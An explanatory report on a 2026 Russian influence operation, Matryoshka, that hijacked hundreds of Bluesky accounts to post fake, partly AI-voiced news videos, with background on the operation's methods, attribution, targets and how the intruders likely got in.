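# The 2026 Russian Influence Campaign That Hijacked Bluesky Accounts to Post AI Fakes

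## What happened on Bluesky in the spring of 2026?

In April and May 2026, someone took over hundreds of accounts on Bluesky, a social network for short public posts, and used them to spread fake news reports. The accounts belonged to real people, including journalists, professors and filmmakers, and many found out only when Bluesky locked them out. The posts mainly disparaged Ukraine and the governments that support it, especially France, and some of the videos used AI to make real people appear to say things they had never said. Researchers at Clemson University linked the posts to the Social Design Agency, a company in Moscow. The New York Times broke the story on 21 May in an article that The Star, in Malaysia, also ran under the title *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda*.

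### Bluesky and its users

Bluesky began in 2019 as a research project inside Twitter (now X) and became a separate company in 2021. Much as on Twitter, people post short texts, pictures and videos, and follow one another. The main difference is that Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets others host accounts on their own servers, although the company still hosts more accounts than anyone else.

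Until February 2024, people needed an invitation to join Bluesky. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), a study of how Bluesky users find accounts to follow, puts the user base at three million when registration opened to everyone and at over 25.9 million by December of that year. Bluesky (2026) reported 41.41 million users at the end of 2025 in its transparency report for that year. By May 2026, according to the Times article in The Star, the network had 42 million users, compared with nearly 600 million for X. Bluesky's total counts accounts, many of them idle, and only about 1.5 million people used the network on a given day in September 2025.

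Bluesky probably appeals to propagandists because many academics and journalists use it. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and backed Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election, and many people in both groups looked for an alternative. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025) matched the Twitter accounts of 276,431 academics against a census of 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. It found that 18% of the academics had opened a Bluesky account by December 2024, with the largest wave of sign-ups around the November election. The share was 31.3% in the arts and humanities and 26.8% in the social sciences, but only 13.3% in medicine and health. Academics who posted about politics were more likely to move than those who did not.

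Academics also drew each other to Bluesky. After a Brazilian court suspended X across the country in August 2024, Quelle and colleagues could observe how academics outside Brazil responded when their Brazilian contacts suddenly left X. This helped them separate the influence of contacts from the tendency of similar people to make similar choices. Combining this with a comparison of matched users, they estimate that an academic's chance of joining Bluesky roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move, then returned to normal within a week.

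Most of these people kept their X accounts. Only 18.6% of the academics who joined Bluesky had deleted theirs by early 2025, and Quelle and colleagues interpret the second account as a kind of insurance against whatever X might do next. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in a sample of "news influencers", people who regularly discuss current events on social media. The share with a Bluesky account rose from 21% before the 2024 election to 43% by March 2025, but most stayed on X and kept posting there frequently.

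Bluesky is a small network with an unusually high proportion of influential users, some of whom presumably do not check their accounts often. An intruder can post from a neglected account for some time before its owner notices.

### Fake, impersonated and hijacked accounts

An influence operation is a coordinated, disguised attempt to sway opinion, usually run or paid for by a state. For example, Doppelgänger, an operation researchers attribute to the Social Design Agency, publishes its articles on copies of real news sites so that readers think real newspapers wrote them. An embassy that argues its government's case under its own name is doing ordinary public relations, because it doesn't hide who is speaking.

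Such operations can get accounts to post from in several ways. The easiest is to open fake ones, either anonymously or in the name of an invented person. In January 2025, heise online's *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky* described a campaign with hundreds of fake accounts on the network. The disinformation researcher Saman Nazari thought the campaign pointed to Doppelgänger.

An impersonation account is a new account that someone opens in a real person's name. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) documents a set of these on Bluesky from January and February 2025, just before Germany's federal election. The operators chose moderately known people, from political candidates to university staff, who were on Twitter but had not yet joined Bluesky, so their names were still available. The accounts then promoted the German right.

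A hijacked account is a real person's account that someone else is using without permission. Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, posts rarely and mostly about natural resources. In April 2026, a video appeared on his account blaming a shortage of French police on France's support for Ukraine. Gilbert learned of it from a New York Times reporter.

A suspicious reader can often spot an impersonation account because it is new and has few followers and no history, but Gilbert's account was really his and had a real history. Even a verification badge, which Bluesky introduced in 2025 to mark authentic accounts of public interest, would not have helped, because it confirms who owns an account, not who wrote the latest post.

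Voice cloning, the use of AI to produce speech in a particular person's voice, appeared on Bluesky more than a year before the hijackings. *Pro-Russian disinformation makes its Bluesky debut* (2025), an AFP report that ran in Courthouse News, described a video in which a law professor at Aix-Marseille University seemed to complain about the organisation of the Paris Olympics and the state of the French economy. The caption pointed to the sanctions against Russia. Somebody had replaced the sound of a video from the university's Instagram account, where AFP found the original. In the original, the professor reviews the department's year and does not mention the French economy.

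Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated or implied degree of confidence. Bluesky's transparency report, for example, attributes some of the influence operations of 2025 to actors "likely operating from Russia", while the British government has described certain plans of the Social Design Agency as "almost certainly" ordered by the Russian president's office. Confidence can also vary within a single attribution. An analyst may be confident that a batch of posts comes from one operation, fairly confident about which firm carries it out, and less sure who ordered it.

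### The operation, the firm and the researchers

Matryoshka, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a Russian influence operation that posts fake media reports and presses journalists and fact-checkers to look into them. It is also called Operation Overload and Storm-1679, according to *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks disinformation and extremism. The activity goes back to 2023, though the Times dates the operation to 2024. It got its name in January 2024 from an investigation by AFP and the research collective Antibot4Navalny, which Recorded Future (2024) summarises.

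The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow firm under US, EU and UK sanctions for running influence operations for the Kremlin. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub investigates disguised campaigns on social media. Students do some of this work in a course, and the hub's *Creative Inquiry* page for it lists earlier reports on Chinese, Indian and Russian operations. The dTeam, a collective of internet monitors that tracks Russian influence operations, had already helped Clemson investigate the impersonation accounts of early 2025.

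### Timeline

- 25 March 2026: Clemson publishes the report by Fecher and colleagues on Matryoshka's impersonation accounts, a year after the events it covers.
- April 2026: the first waves of posts from hijacked accounts appear. The Times gives the month and no exact day.
- 11 April: Russia blocks Bluesky at home. Xynou (2026), in *Russia blocked Bluesky*, found that the first signs of blocking coincided with the site's entry in the official blocking registry. The Russian censor ordered the site unblocked two days later, yet the block persisted on several networks. Nothing connects this with the hijackings apart from the date.
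- 28 April: Bluesky suspends the account of Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner, after a fake report appears on it.
- 11 May: the UK imposes sanctions on 49 people who work for the SDA, and accuses the firm of planning to influence politics in Armenia.
- Mid-May: the waves continue until at least the week before the Times article.
- 21 May: The New York Times publishes its report, with comments from Bluesky, Clemson and some of the account owners. Other outlets pick it up the next day, including The Independent's *Russia is hacking its way onto social media platform Bluesky*.
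- 27 May: Bluesky's safety team publishes a statement with its own explanation of how the intruders got in.
- 29 May: AFP publishes a second detailed report, which ran as Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026).
- 7 June: Armenia holds its parliamentary election.

The list includes the Armenian vote because Armenia, along with France, was a main subject of the hijacked accounts' posts. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan has been moving the former Soviet republic towards the West, and *Armenia election* (Jones, 2026) described the vote as a test of that policy. His party won 49.8% of the vote and 64 of the 105 seats, according to PISM's *Pashinyan's party wins parliamentary elections* (2026). Moscow did not want this result, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a few hundred Bluesky accounts, whose posts were at most a tiny part of what Armenian voters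 saw.

The waves began in April 2026, though some reports put the start a year too early. CyberMaterial, a security news site, dates it to April 2025, perhaps because the Times article gives the month without a year. But the Times article is from May 2026 and places Gilbert's video in the previous month. The post on Wood's account was about the man charged with trying to assassinate Trump at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, which was also in April 2026. And Bluesky's list of the tactics it observed during 2025 includes impersonation of journalists and researchers, misleading identities and AI-generated media, but not takeovers of real accounts.

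### Who reported what

Almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes from three groups of people, who were in a position to know different things.

Bluesky is the source for the number of posts it removed (as many as a couple of thousand), for how many people saw them, and for the claim that nobody broke into its own systems. Its safety team says the intruders probably used passwords that had leaked in data breaches. Outsiders have little way to check any of this, and Bluesky has a reason to prefer blaming old passwords over its own security. The explanation could still be right, since accounts are very commonly hijacked this way.

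Clemson and the dTeam attributed the campaign to the SDA and to Matryoshka. In the passages that the Times and AFP quote, Bluesky describes Russian influence operations as an industry-wide problem and refers to "state-backed influence activity", but it does not name the SDA. The headlines nevertheless give the impression that Bluesky itself identified the Kremlin as the culprit. The UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* came out ten days before the Times report and does not mention Bluesky. It supports the view that the SDA works for the Kremlin, but it does not show that the SDA hijacked these accounts.

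Darren Linvill, a director of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, told AFP he had personally tracked "a couple of hundred" hacked accounts and thought the true number was probably far higher. AFP also saw a database of compromised accounts compiled by an internet monitor, but a Clemson researcher had passed it on, so it is not a fully independent check on Clemson's work. The number of hacked accounts can't be stated much more precisely than "hundreds". The larger figure of a couple of thousand refers to posts, not accounts.

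Gilbert, Wood and several other owners confirmed that their accounts had carried material they did not write. This is the best evidence that the hijackings were real, because it does not depend on Bluesky's data or Clemson's methods. But the owners know very little about the cause, and none could say who was responsible. Wood told the Times that Bluesky had given few details and suggested only that the account might have been compromised. Wood had not posted for several days, so a hack "made the most sense".

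The sources differ somewhat on how new the tactic was. The Times described the hacking of real accounts as an apparently novel strategy for Russia. Bluesky's safety team replied, in effect, that the same actors had done it elsewhere for years and had only now tried it on Bluesky. Arab News reported that Linvill considers hacked accounts a frequent tool but had never seen Russia use them on this scale. Joseph Bodnar, an ISD researcher who was not involved in the Clemson work, told the Times that hijacked accounts on X are usually "random, obscure accounts with crazy avatars", and thought the choice of moderately well-known owners was the unusual part. But Bluesky's safety team said most of the accounts were old and dormant, so the intruders could equally have taken whatever accounts they could open, some of which happened to belong to people with a reputation.

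## How does the Matryoshka operation work?

Well before the Bluesky hijackings, Matryoshka developed its methods on X and on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. The most detailed description of these methods is *Operation Overload* (2024), by the Finnish company CheckFirst with the non-profit Reset Tech. (Clemson's later report on the impersonation accounts has the same main title.) The researchers gathered more than 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024, obtained 221 emails from 20 organisations that had received them, and identified 100 X accounts that spread the material.

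### The path of a fake

On 2 February 2024, an account on X posted a fake film poster, supposedly made by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. CheckFirst recorded what happened to the poster on X, and its other examples show what usually happens before and after that stage.

The operators start with a claim, often one tied to a real event. French authorities faced more bedbug infestations in 2023, and by spring 2024 fake videos were warning of an epidemic at the Paris Olympics. Just after the US House of Representatives approved military aid for Ukraine in April 2024, a video with the New York Times logo claimed Hamas had warned that the weapons would end up with terrorists. Ukraine was the main subject of 92 of the roughly 150 videos that CheckFirst analysed, and of almost all the 53 pictures of graffiti.

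More than 85% of the videos were disguised with the logo of a real Western news outlet, most often a French or German one. They were short, with subtitles, background music and old footage from YouTube. One video with the logo of the Bavarian news channel BR24 claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had stolen tropical fish from the Berlin Aquarium, eaten them and ended up in hospital. The photo of the man came from a Russian dating site.

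Someone apparently designed each piece of graffiti on a computer, laid it over a photo of a real street in France or Germany, and sometimes put the result into a fake newspaper screenshot, so that one fabrication seemed to have several sources. An image forensics specialist at Ghent University found signs of forgery in 42 of the 53 pictures, though the signs were weak in ten of those.

The fakes usually appeared first in a small group of Russian-language Telegram channels. CheckFirst found three of them posting the same graffiti picture within one second of each other, from a file that a single Telegram user had uploaded about 15 seconds earlier. The fakes then spread to Russian social networks and pro-Kremlin websites, including state media. The operation thus reached a Russian audience before it approached anyone in the West, and those readers could easily believe that a Western newsroom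 had published the videos. The operators could also link to the websites later.

On X, the operators used one account to post the fake and another to draw attention to it. CheckFirst calls these the "seeder" and the "pinger". A few hours after the film poster appeared, its pinger began replying to other people's posts with a link to it. The pinger wrote 128 replies within a few hours and reached more than 140 organisations, including the Bosnian fact-checker Istinomjer. After such a burst, most accounts go quiet or swap roles.

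The network aimed nearly 2,400 posts at more than 800 organisations, according to CheckFirst. The targets came from over 75 countries and included more than 200 fact-checkers. Some were tagged only because a reply on X also tags everyone the original post mentions.

The format on X has since become simpler. The typical post of 2026 has one sentence introducing the claim, tags for multiple news organisations (16 in one example) and a fake video or image, according to *An old dog with no new tricks*, a study for ISD (Maristany de las Casas, 2026).

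At least 20 of the 100 accounts in CheckFirst's sample were old accounts that the operators seem to have taken from their owners. One belonged to a teenager in Puerto Rico who opened it in 2012 and stopped posting in March 2014. In November 2023, with the teenager's photo still on the profile, the account started sending a fake video to journalists. So the tactic was more than two years old when it reached Bluesky, which fits what Bluesky's safety team said.

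Emails come last. The senders used Gmail addresses, posed as concerned citizens and chose subject lines like "Please check". The links led mostly to Telegram and X, and different organisations often received the same text. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and, CheckFirst reports, stopped for the long weekend of 9 and 10 May 2024. The researchers thought that the senders were observing Western bank holidays, since 9 May was Ascension Day that year. But it was also Victory Day, a public holiday in Russia, so the gap says little about whose calendar the senders followed. (It may not even have been complete, because CheckFirst also describes a picture that circulated by email on 9 May.)

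Bots inflate the fake's view count to make it look popular. Maristany de las Casas recorded one post with nine views right after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. Fact-checkers tend to ignore claims that nobody has seen, so the inflated count presumably makes the request to check the fake more persuasive, but it may equally be meant to impress whoever pays for the operation.

CheckFirst also tracked posts about one fake over time. They peaked as fact-checkers published their debunks, and then the promotion stopped. Some weeks later the same fake reappeared in scattered posts, possibly to prompt another round of checks.

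### Why would an operation want a debunk?

The operators seem to have wanted publicity for their forgeries, even if it came as a debunk. Nearly 70% of the accounts that the pingers contacted belonged to journalists, news outlets and fact-checkers, and an operation that only wanted to fool the public would have little reason to alert them. CheckFirst considers an email exchange from February 2024 proof of this motive. A journalist at CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, replied to one of the operation's emails with an assessment of the stories in it. The sender expressed trust in CORRECTIV's judgement and asked whether as many people as possible could see its work. This is weak evidence by itself, because I'd expect anyone posing as a concerned citizen to write much the same thing.

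A debunk can help the operators in several ways. It shows a newspaper's readers a claim from an account with hardly any followers. Some readers may later remember the claim better than the correction, because people tend to believe statements they have seen several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. CheckFirst uses this effect to explain the tactic but did not test whether it changed anyone's mind in this case. A cautious verdict such as "partially true" also gives the operators something to quote. Checking trivial claims, such as the one about stolen aquarium fish, also leaves fact-checkers less time for lies that matter more.

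Maristany de las Casas adds that ISD's analysts think the operation came to seek headlines that exaggerate its influence, because these spread distrust and show its funders that it still matters. On this view, an article that raises alarm about Matryoshka helps the operators more than the fake that prompted it. An operation that has its main effect through people's belief in its power is sometimes called a perception hack.

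The burden on newsrooms is easier to document than the benefit to Russia. For a sample of about 50 fakes, CheckFirst found 250 articles by fact-checkers and other media. It thought the total for its whole collection would be at least two or three times higher. Some stories attracted dozens of articles because many organisations debunked the same video. Fact-checkers in Eastern Europe, especially Ukraine, did much of this work. The 250 articles are only a rough measure of the burden, because nobody counted the hours and some of the articles would have been worth writing anyway. Recorded Future cited the same figure as evidence of "moderate success" in the operation's first months.

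The European Fact-Checking Standards Network was more sceptical in its response to the CheckFirst report, saying that its members had largely recognised the fake tips and had not been misled (EFCSN, 2024). The network has an interest in presenting its members as resilient, but many of them had identified the emails early and passed them to the researchers. This is compatible with CheckFirst's count, because a fact-checker who debunks a video without being fooled by it still spends time on it and may give it the publicity that the operators wanted.

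CheckFirst advises against reporting on isolated fakes. In its third report on the operation, which covers the period from September 2024, it asks journalists who do mention one to explain the campaign behind it. ISD also had to decide how to cover the operation in its 2026 study. Maristany de las Casas acknowledges that exposing the operation can prepare people for its tricks but also make it better known, and focuses on its mistakes and weak reach.

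### How fact-checkers adapted

By about early 2025, the emails were causing fact-checkers in southeast Europe much less trouble. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, journalists at three fact-checking outlets described how they had learned to recognise the emails. Jordi Ilić of Faktograf, in Croatia, recalled that the first few had seemed like legitimate inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. In Montenegro, Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje said that the emails never disrupted the newsroom as a whole but did waste staff time.

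The emails were repetitive, which made the fact-checkers' job easier. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje, in Serbia, described them as full of links and words like "scandal" and "shock", and always in English, even when sent to Serbian journalists. Once fact-checkers had compared examples and warned each other, they could ignore most of the messages. Ilić and Radojević still saw a risk that other newsrooms might not know the trick, and that someone who had received harmless links for months might eventually click on one that installs spyware.

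The experience of these three outlets shows that a newsroom can adapt, but they are a small sample of specialists who deal with disinformation every day, so it doesn't tell us how a local paper would cope. When CheckFirst published an update in September 2024, its technology chief said that exposure had not discouraged the operators and that they had begun to target the US election. The third report counts over 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since that month, with more AI-made material than before. CheckFirst can only count the emails that recipients hand over, so these figures don't reliably measure growth, but they do show that the operation continued.

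### Three names and a starting date

The collective Antibot4Navalny named the operation Matryoshka because its bots hide behind one another like nesting dolls, according to *Russia's Matryoshka bots launch disinfo campaign claiming Ukraine runs "secret prisons"* by the independent Russian outlet The Insider (2026). VIGINUM, the French government agency that counters foreign digital interference, adopted the name and also credits the collective with it.

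CheckFirst and Reset Tech introduced the name "Operation Overload" in June 2024 to cover Telegram channels and emails as well as the activity on X that AFP and Antibot4Navalny had already described. CheckFirst's Amaury Lesplingart called Overload "'Matryoshka' on steroids". Matryoshka was at first a name for one part of Overload, but researchers now use the two names interchangeably. Microsoft used its own name, Storm-1679, in its reports on the 2024 Olympics and the US presidential election.

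Journalists sometimes confuse Matryoshka with Storm-1516, another Russian operation, as the European Broadcasting Union did in an article about the German elections. Matryoshka also differs from Doppelgänger because its fakes can mislead people directly on Telegram or X, without sending them to a cloned news site. An analyst who spoke to VSquare, a network of investigative journalists in central Europe, traced Overload to email campaigns with links to fake videos and thought the operations had some organisational relationship.

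Matryoshka began no later than the summer of 2023. CheckFirst has emails from August 2023 and videos from July. Faktograf's staff remember suspicious tags on X from about the time of the first emails, which supports the date independently of CheckFirst's collection. VIGINUM also gives August 2023, but it cites CheckFirst for the date. ISD puts the start in 2023. In Germany, *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026), an analysis for the research centre CeMAS, gives September 2023 at the latest. The Times dates the start to 2024, possibly because Antibot4Navalny and AFP made the operation public that year.

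According to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), SDA documents contained instructions for fake Western news videos as early as 2022. These instructions don't show that Matryoshka was already running then.

### ISD's study of the German campaign

In September 2026 Germans voted in state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin, and in local elections in Lower Saxony. Maristany de las Casas and ISD's monitoring team found 269 Matryoshka posts on X about these elections between 24 June and 1 September. The volume was close to what ISD had seen before the national elections in Hungary and Armenia.

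A little over a third of the posts (103) referred to the September elections in general and mostly attacked the parties in the federal government. Another 94 were about Saxony-Anhalt, and most of these attacked individual candidates. The operators accused candidates of abuse, corruption, drug addiction, organ harvesting and vote-buying, among other things, and one Left party candidate of four unrelated offences in three weeks. They left out the far-right AfD and the left-wing populist BSW, both of which want to end sanctions against Russia.

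The posts appeared on 21 different days, all of them weekdays. This almost certainly reflects a working week, since the chance of it happening with randomly chosen days is less than one in a thousand. Posts appeared between 9 am and 9 pm German time, with 61.2% between 3 pm and 7 pm, often in bursts about eight minutes apart. ISD compares this to an office schedule, but the hours are weaker evidence than the days because a twelve-hour window would fit offices in many countries.

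Only seven of the 269 posts were in German, even though 20 of the 31 outlets the operators imitated were German. Most posts were in English, a few were in Spanish or Portuguese, and one was in Korean. Maristany de las Casas treats this as poor adaptation to the local context, and it surely is if the aim was to persuade voters in Magdeburg. English makes more sense if the operators mainly wanted to reach international media and fact-checkers, or to use the same posts for several audiences.

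The operators took most of the accusations from earlier attacks on politicians in Hungary and Armenia and changed the names. They also reused a clip of the actor James Marsters from Cameo, a website where fans pay celebrities for personal video messages. They had altered it with AI so that he appeared to oppose weapons for Ukraine, then posted it again with a hashtag calling for the division of Germany. About 40% of the videos in the German campaign seem to have had AI voiceovers, some imitating celebrities and others sounding like newsreaders.

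ISD found little sign of interest from real users and concludes that most of the engagement was artificial. One post had 110,200 views and 405 likes but no comments, and the account behind it had two followers. It is hard to see how a post from an unknown account could get so many views without a single reply. On another post, ISD found that all the likes arrived in a single spike within an hour of publication. These are individual examples, and ISD does not say how many of the 269 posts showed the same pattern.

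The operators also made mistakes, such as misspelling names, assigning candidates to the wrong party and attaching a video about one politician to a caption about another. In a Spanish post, they called Germany's Free Democratic Party (FDP) the "SvDP". That abbreviation matches the party's Russian name, *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*, rather than its Spanish or German name. The text was therefore probably written by a Russian speaker or translated from Russian, though this doesn't show which organisation the writer worked for.

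Other researchers documented the same campaign at a similar scale. Smirnova and Meyer found 141 separate videos between 30 June and 28 August, with false claims about 53 politicians. DW's *Fact check* (2026) had already identified more than 180 posts on X, Bluesky and TikTok by 3 August, using an archive that Antibot4Navalny maintains. The numbers differ because CeMAS counted separate videos, while ISD and DW counted posts, and DW included more platforms.

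### What the operation did from August to November 2026

One target was Eric Stehr, a student running for the Left party in Saxony-Anhalt. Fake reports in the style of major German media linked Stehr to a murder and to scandals at a university. The police told DW they were not investigating Stehr, and the university knew of no such scandals. Stehr asked X to remove one of the videos, but X saw no reason to do so.

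The subject shifted to election fraud around the 6 September vote in Saxony-Anhalt. DW examined fake videos claiming that the conservative CDU was using the names of Nazi soldiers to register false ballots. One video attributed evidence of vote-rigging to Lars Wienand, a journalist who covers disinformation for the news site T-Online. Wienand had reported no such evidence, and told DW that his name had been misused this way before.

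The operators also targeted the French presidential election of April 2027. On 4 August, The Insider reported on eight videos about Gabriel Attal, the candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party. The videos imitated eight French news outlets and described different scandals, but all ended by predicting that the scandal would weaken Attal's standing. Attal filed a legal complaint the next day. The Insider later reported that VIGINUM had told AFP it linked the campaign to Matryoshka with a high degree of confidence. By the end of August, the operators had added the Swedish prime minister to their stories about Attal.

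In early September the operators falsely accused Germany of embezzling money from a plan to supply Ukraine with 5,000 drones. They then targeted the US midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with the CNN logo in which actors including Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd seemed to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles. The posts appeared on X on 11 and 12 September. The 12th was a Saturday, so either the operators sometimes work at weekends or a few posts went out late on Friday, when it was already Saturday in another time zone.

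In October the operators accused Macron of militarism and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, of profiting from aid to Ukraine. In their next campaign, they responded to news within two days. On 2 November, residents of a village near Kyiv said that dozens of soldiers had turned up in the basement of a private house. By 4 November, Antibot4Navalny had given The Insider more than ten fake posts and videos about it. These called the basement one of hundreds of "secret prisons" and added claims about a mass grave, kidnapped Poles and planned protests in France. Some carried the logo of Human Rights Watch or the United Nations, which may make readers less likely to dismiss them as partisan.

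A few days later the operation was exploiting riots in France to make the government look weak, according to *Covert Russian network uses France's riots to paint Macron's government as weak* (Mukhina, 2026), which cites a Reuters story. On 11 November it began a campaign about Spain's 29 November election. Fake reports from El País and Euronews blamed the housing shortage and other Spanish troubles on support for Ukraine. A fake front page of the French newspaper La Croix carried the claim that elections would change nothing, while other items called for leaving the EU, lifting the sanctions against Russia or making Catalonia independent. The Insider notes that a video with the AFP logo gave no source for its claim that 71% of Europeans don't believe elections can improve their situation.

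Much of this record depends on Antibot4Navalny, which supplied the examples to The Insider, DW and Maldita.es, the Spanish fact-checker that published *La operación rusa 'Matrioska' lanza una campaña para interferir en las elecciones* (2026). Several articles about the same campaign are therefore not independent discoveries. ISD and CeMAS did their own monitoring in Germany, and VIGINUM assessed the attacks on Attal. The Spanish and American campaigns have less outside confirmation, although their fake logos, borrowed experts and repeated slogans closely match those of the earlier campaigns. X had removed several of the Spanish campaign's posts and suspended some of the accounts by the time Maldita.es published its article.

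## Whose accounts were hijacked, and how were they taken over?

Russian operations had been active on Bluesky for more than a year before the hijackings, almost entirely through accounts they had opened themselves. Few people reacted to those accounts and Bluesky removed most of them, which may be why the later campaign hijacked existing accounts instead.

### Russian accounts on Bluesky in 2025

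On 17 January 2025, more than 100 German-language accounts began replying to strangers on Bluesky with complaints about Ukraine and the German government. Within a week the operation had published over 4,900 posts, according to *Sky's the Limit* (2025), a report by Alliance4Europe, a non-profit that tracks foreign interference in Europe. Two accounts wrote more than 4,300 of them in under five days.

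The operators put very little work into the accounts, which seem to have been registered in bulk around 12 January. Most had Bluesky's default profile picture, an empty description and a name that didn't fit the country they were addressing. They followed only Bluesky's official account, and their replies rarely got more than one like. By 20 January, only 33 of the first hundred or so accounts were still online.

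Alliance4Europe thought Doppelgänger was very likely responsible, because the messages and behaviour matched what it had seen on X, but said it would need IP addresses and other technical data to be certain. On X, Doppelgänger uses one account to publish a post and another to spread it by linking to it in replies. Bluesky didn't show a preview of a post linked this way, so the accounts there put the message directly into the reply. Alliance4Europe suspected this was a trial run and warned that the Social Design Agency might return to Bluesky with something more sophisticated.

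Matryoshka arrived a little earlier, at the end of 2024, and its operators set up their accounts more carefully. According to heise online, the collective Antibot4Navalny saw them copy a real person's profile and posts from X to a new Bluesky account, then add fakes among the copied posts. A March 2026 Clemson report by Fecher and colleagues documents these impersonation accounts. Anyone who searched Bluesky for one of the real people would presumably have found only the fake account.

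The method worked only as long as the real person stayed away. Many others used it too, and not only Russians. In late November 2024, Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that 44 of the 100 most-followed named people on Bluesky had at least one duplicate account posing as them, according to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*.

By the second quarter of 2025, Matryoshka's Bluesky accounts were posing as media staff. ISD studied dozens of them and found that Bluesky had removed more than 90% of their posts, which averaged less than one like each. On X, the share of the operation's posts impersonating individuals, such as journalists or academics, fell by 30 percentage points that quarter, to 7%. Copying Euronews's logo takes less research than impersonating a particular professor, and ISD thought the operators were trying to make their content faster and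 simpler to produce.

Another Russian-aligned network reached Bluesky without opening accounts there. From September 2025, it posted on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, and used a "bridge", a program that copies posts from one network to another. *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services*, by IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators on such networks, reported that many of the accounts followed only the bridge. CheckFirst's *Roska Bridge* (2026) found that Bluesky blocked some of the copies, but that the originals usually stayed up because moderation on each Mastodon server applies only to that server.

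### What a real account offers

All these accounts had to build an audience from nothing. A hijacked account already has an old creation date, a posting history, a verifiable name and, usually, some followers.

Buyers on markets for social media accounts want older or verified profiles because these can get past security checks and other users already trust them, according to DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024*. The buyers include spammers, fraudsters and people who spread disinformation. DomainTools describes these markets in general, so this doesn't show that anyone was selling the Bluesky accounts.

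The January 2025 accounts had no audience of their own, so they had to reply to strangers hundreds of times a day, which made them conspicuous. A hijacked account can reach its owner's followers without doing this. Those followers chose to follow the owner, so they have some reason to believe what the account posts.

An account's history and its owner's name are harder to forge than they look. Matryoshka's operators could copy a person's old posts, but not years of replies from that person's colleagues. Someone who wondered about Ben Gilbert's account could have looked up the Colorado School of Mines and found that he teaches there.

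Hijacking also makes an operation harder to detect automatically. Bluesky looks for influence operations mainly through behaviour and technical signals, such as coordination and the relationships between accounts, according to its transparency report. A hundred accounts opened in the same week that all follow a single profile are easy to group together, but the hijacked accounts of an economist in Colorado and a reporter in Baltimore have no such connection. Moderators then have to rely on what the accounts do after the takeover, such as posting the same kind of video at about the same time, and on any traces of the login.

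The disadvantage for the operator is that the account's owner can still delete the post and change the password. Followers may also notice something is wrong if an account that normally covers natural resources suddenly posts about French police staffing. The owner of a neglected account is less likely to step in. Its followers could still notice the change, but they may have stopped using Bluesky too.

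### The known victims

Together, The New York Times and AFP named five account owners and described a few others. The Times article in The Star covers Gilbert, Wood, the pollster and the anime artist. The AFP report in Arab News adds Ward, Tucker and McAndrews.

| Owner | Occupation | Use of the account before | How the owner found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben Gilbert | Economist, Colorado School of Mines | Posted rarely | A Times reporter asked about the video |
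| Pamela Wood | Political reporter, The Baltimore Banner | Shared her own articles, but had been away for a few days | Bluesky suspended the account |
| Alex Ward | Reporter, The Wall Street Journal | Not reported | Not reported |
| Jake Tucker | Editorial director, PC Gaming Show | Not reported | Probably through Bluesky's ban |
| Mary Beth McAndrews | Filmmaker | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unnamed | Pollster in Texas | Not reported | Not reported |
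| Unnamed | Anime artist | Not reported | Not reported |

The Times also mentions an unnamed Hollywood filmmaker, who may be McAndrews, so the two articles describe either seven or eight people. The database of compromised accounts that AFP saw listed at least one more Wall Street Journal reporter.

Ward told followers that it "looks like someone got into my account" and posted a story about France and Ukraine. Ward later regained control. Tucker wrote that the account was compromised and banned, then came back "somehow".

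In Gilbert's case, by contrast, the video was still up when the Times reporter contacted him, and he deleted it, so the intruder had evidently not locked him out. A thief who wanted to keep the account would normally change the password, but that might have alerted the owner, and an operator who expected Bluesky to remove the post within hours would have had little reason to do so. Some owners have probably never found out about the hijacking, because Bluesky removed the post and they no longer log in.

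This is one reason the number of victims is so uncertain. Linvill's "couple of hundred" is a minimum, and Bluesky's count of removed posts gives a rough maximum, since each account the operators used posted at least once. Neither count includes accounts that were hijacked but never used to post. If Bluesky had removed at most a couple of thousand posts by 21 May and had missed few, the operators had used between about 200 and 2,000 hijacked accounts by then. The lower end seems likelier if they usually posted more than once from each account, but nobody has published the number of posts per account.

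Larger numbers in the press include more than hijacked accounts. *Bluesky blocks 8,526 influence accounts over 1 year targeting state-linked activity* (Hong, 2026) connects Bluesky's removals with the hijacking of existing accounts. But the 8,526 accounts are all those the company removed as state-linked influence activity over a longer period, including fake accounts.

### How the intruders probably got in

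Bluesky's safety team thinks the intruders probably used leaked credentials. After a data breach at an online service, customers' email addresses and passwords may circulate in lists for years. Many people reuse passwords, so anyone with such a list can try the same combinations on other sites and get into some of their accounts, a technique called credential stuffing.

This works even if the second site has no security flaw, because the site receives the correct password and lets the person in unless something else about the login looks suspicious. Bluesky could therefore say that many accounts had been compromised but that its own systems "were not breached". In a breach of Bluesky itself, the intruders would have stolen data from the company or bypassed its login system, and every user would have had reason to worry.

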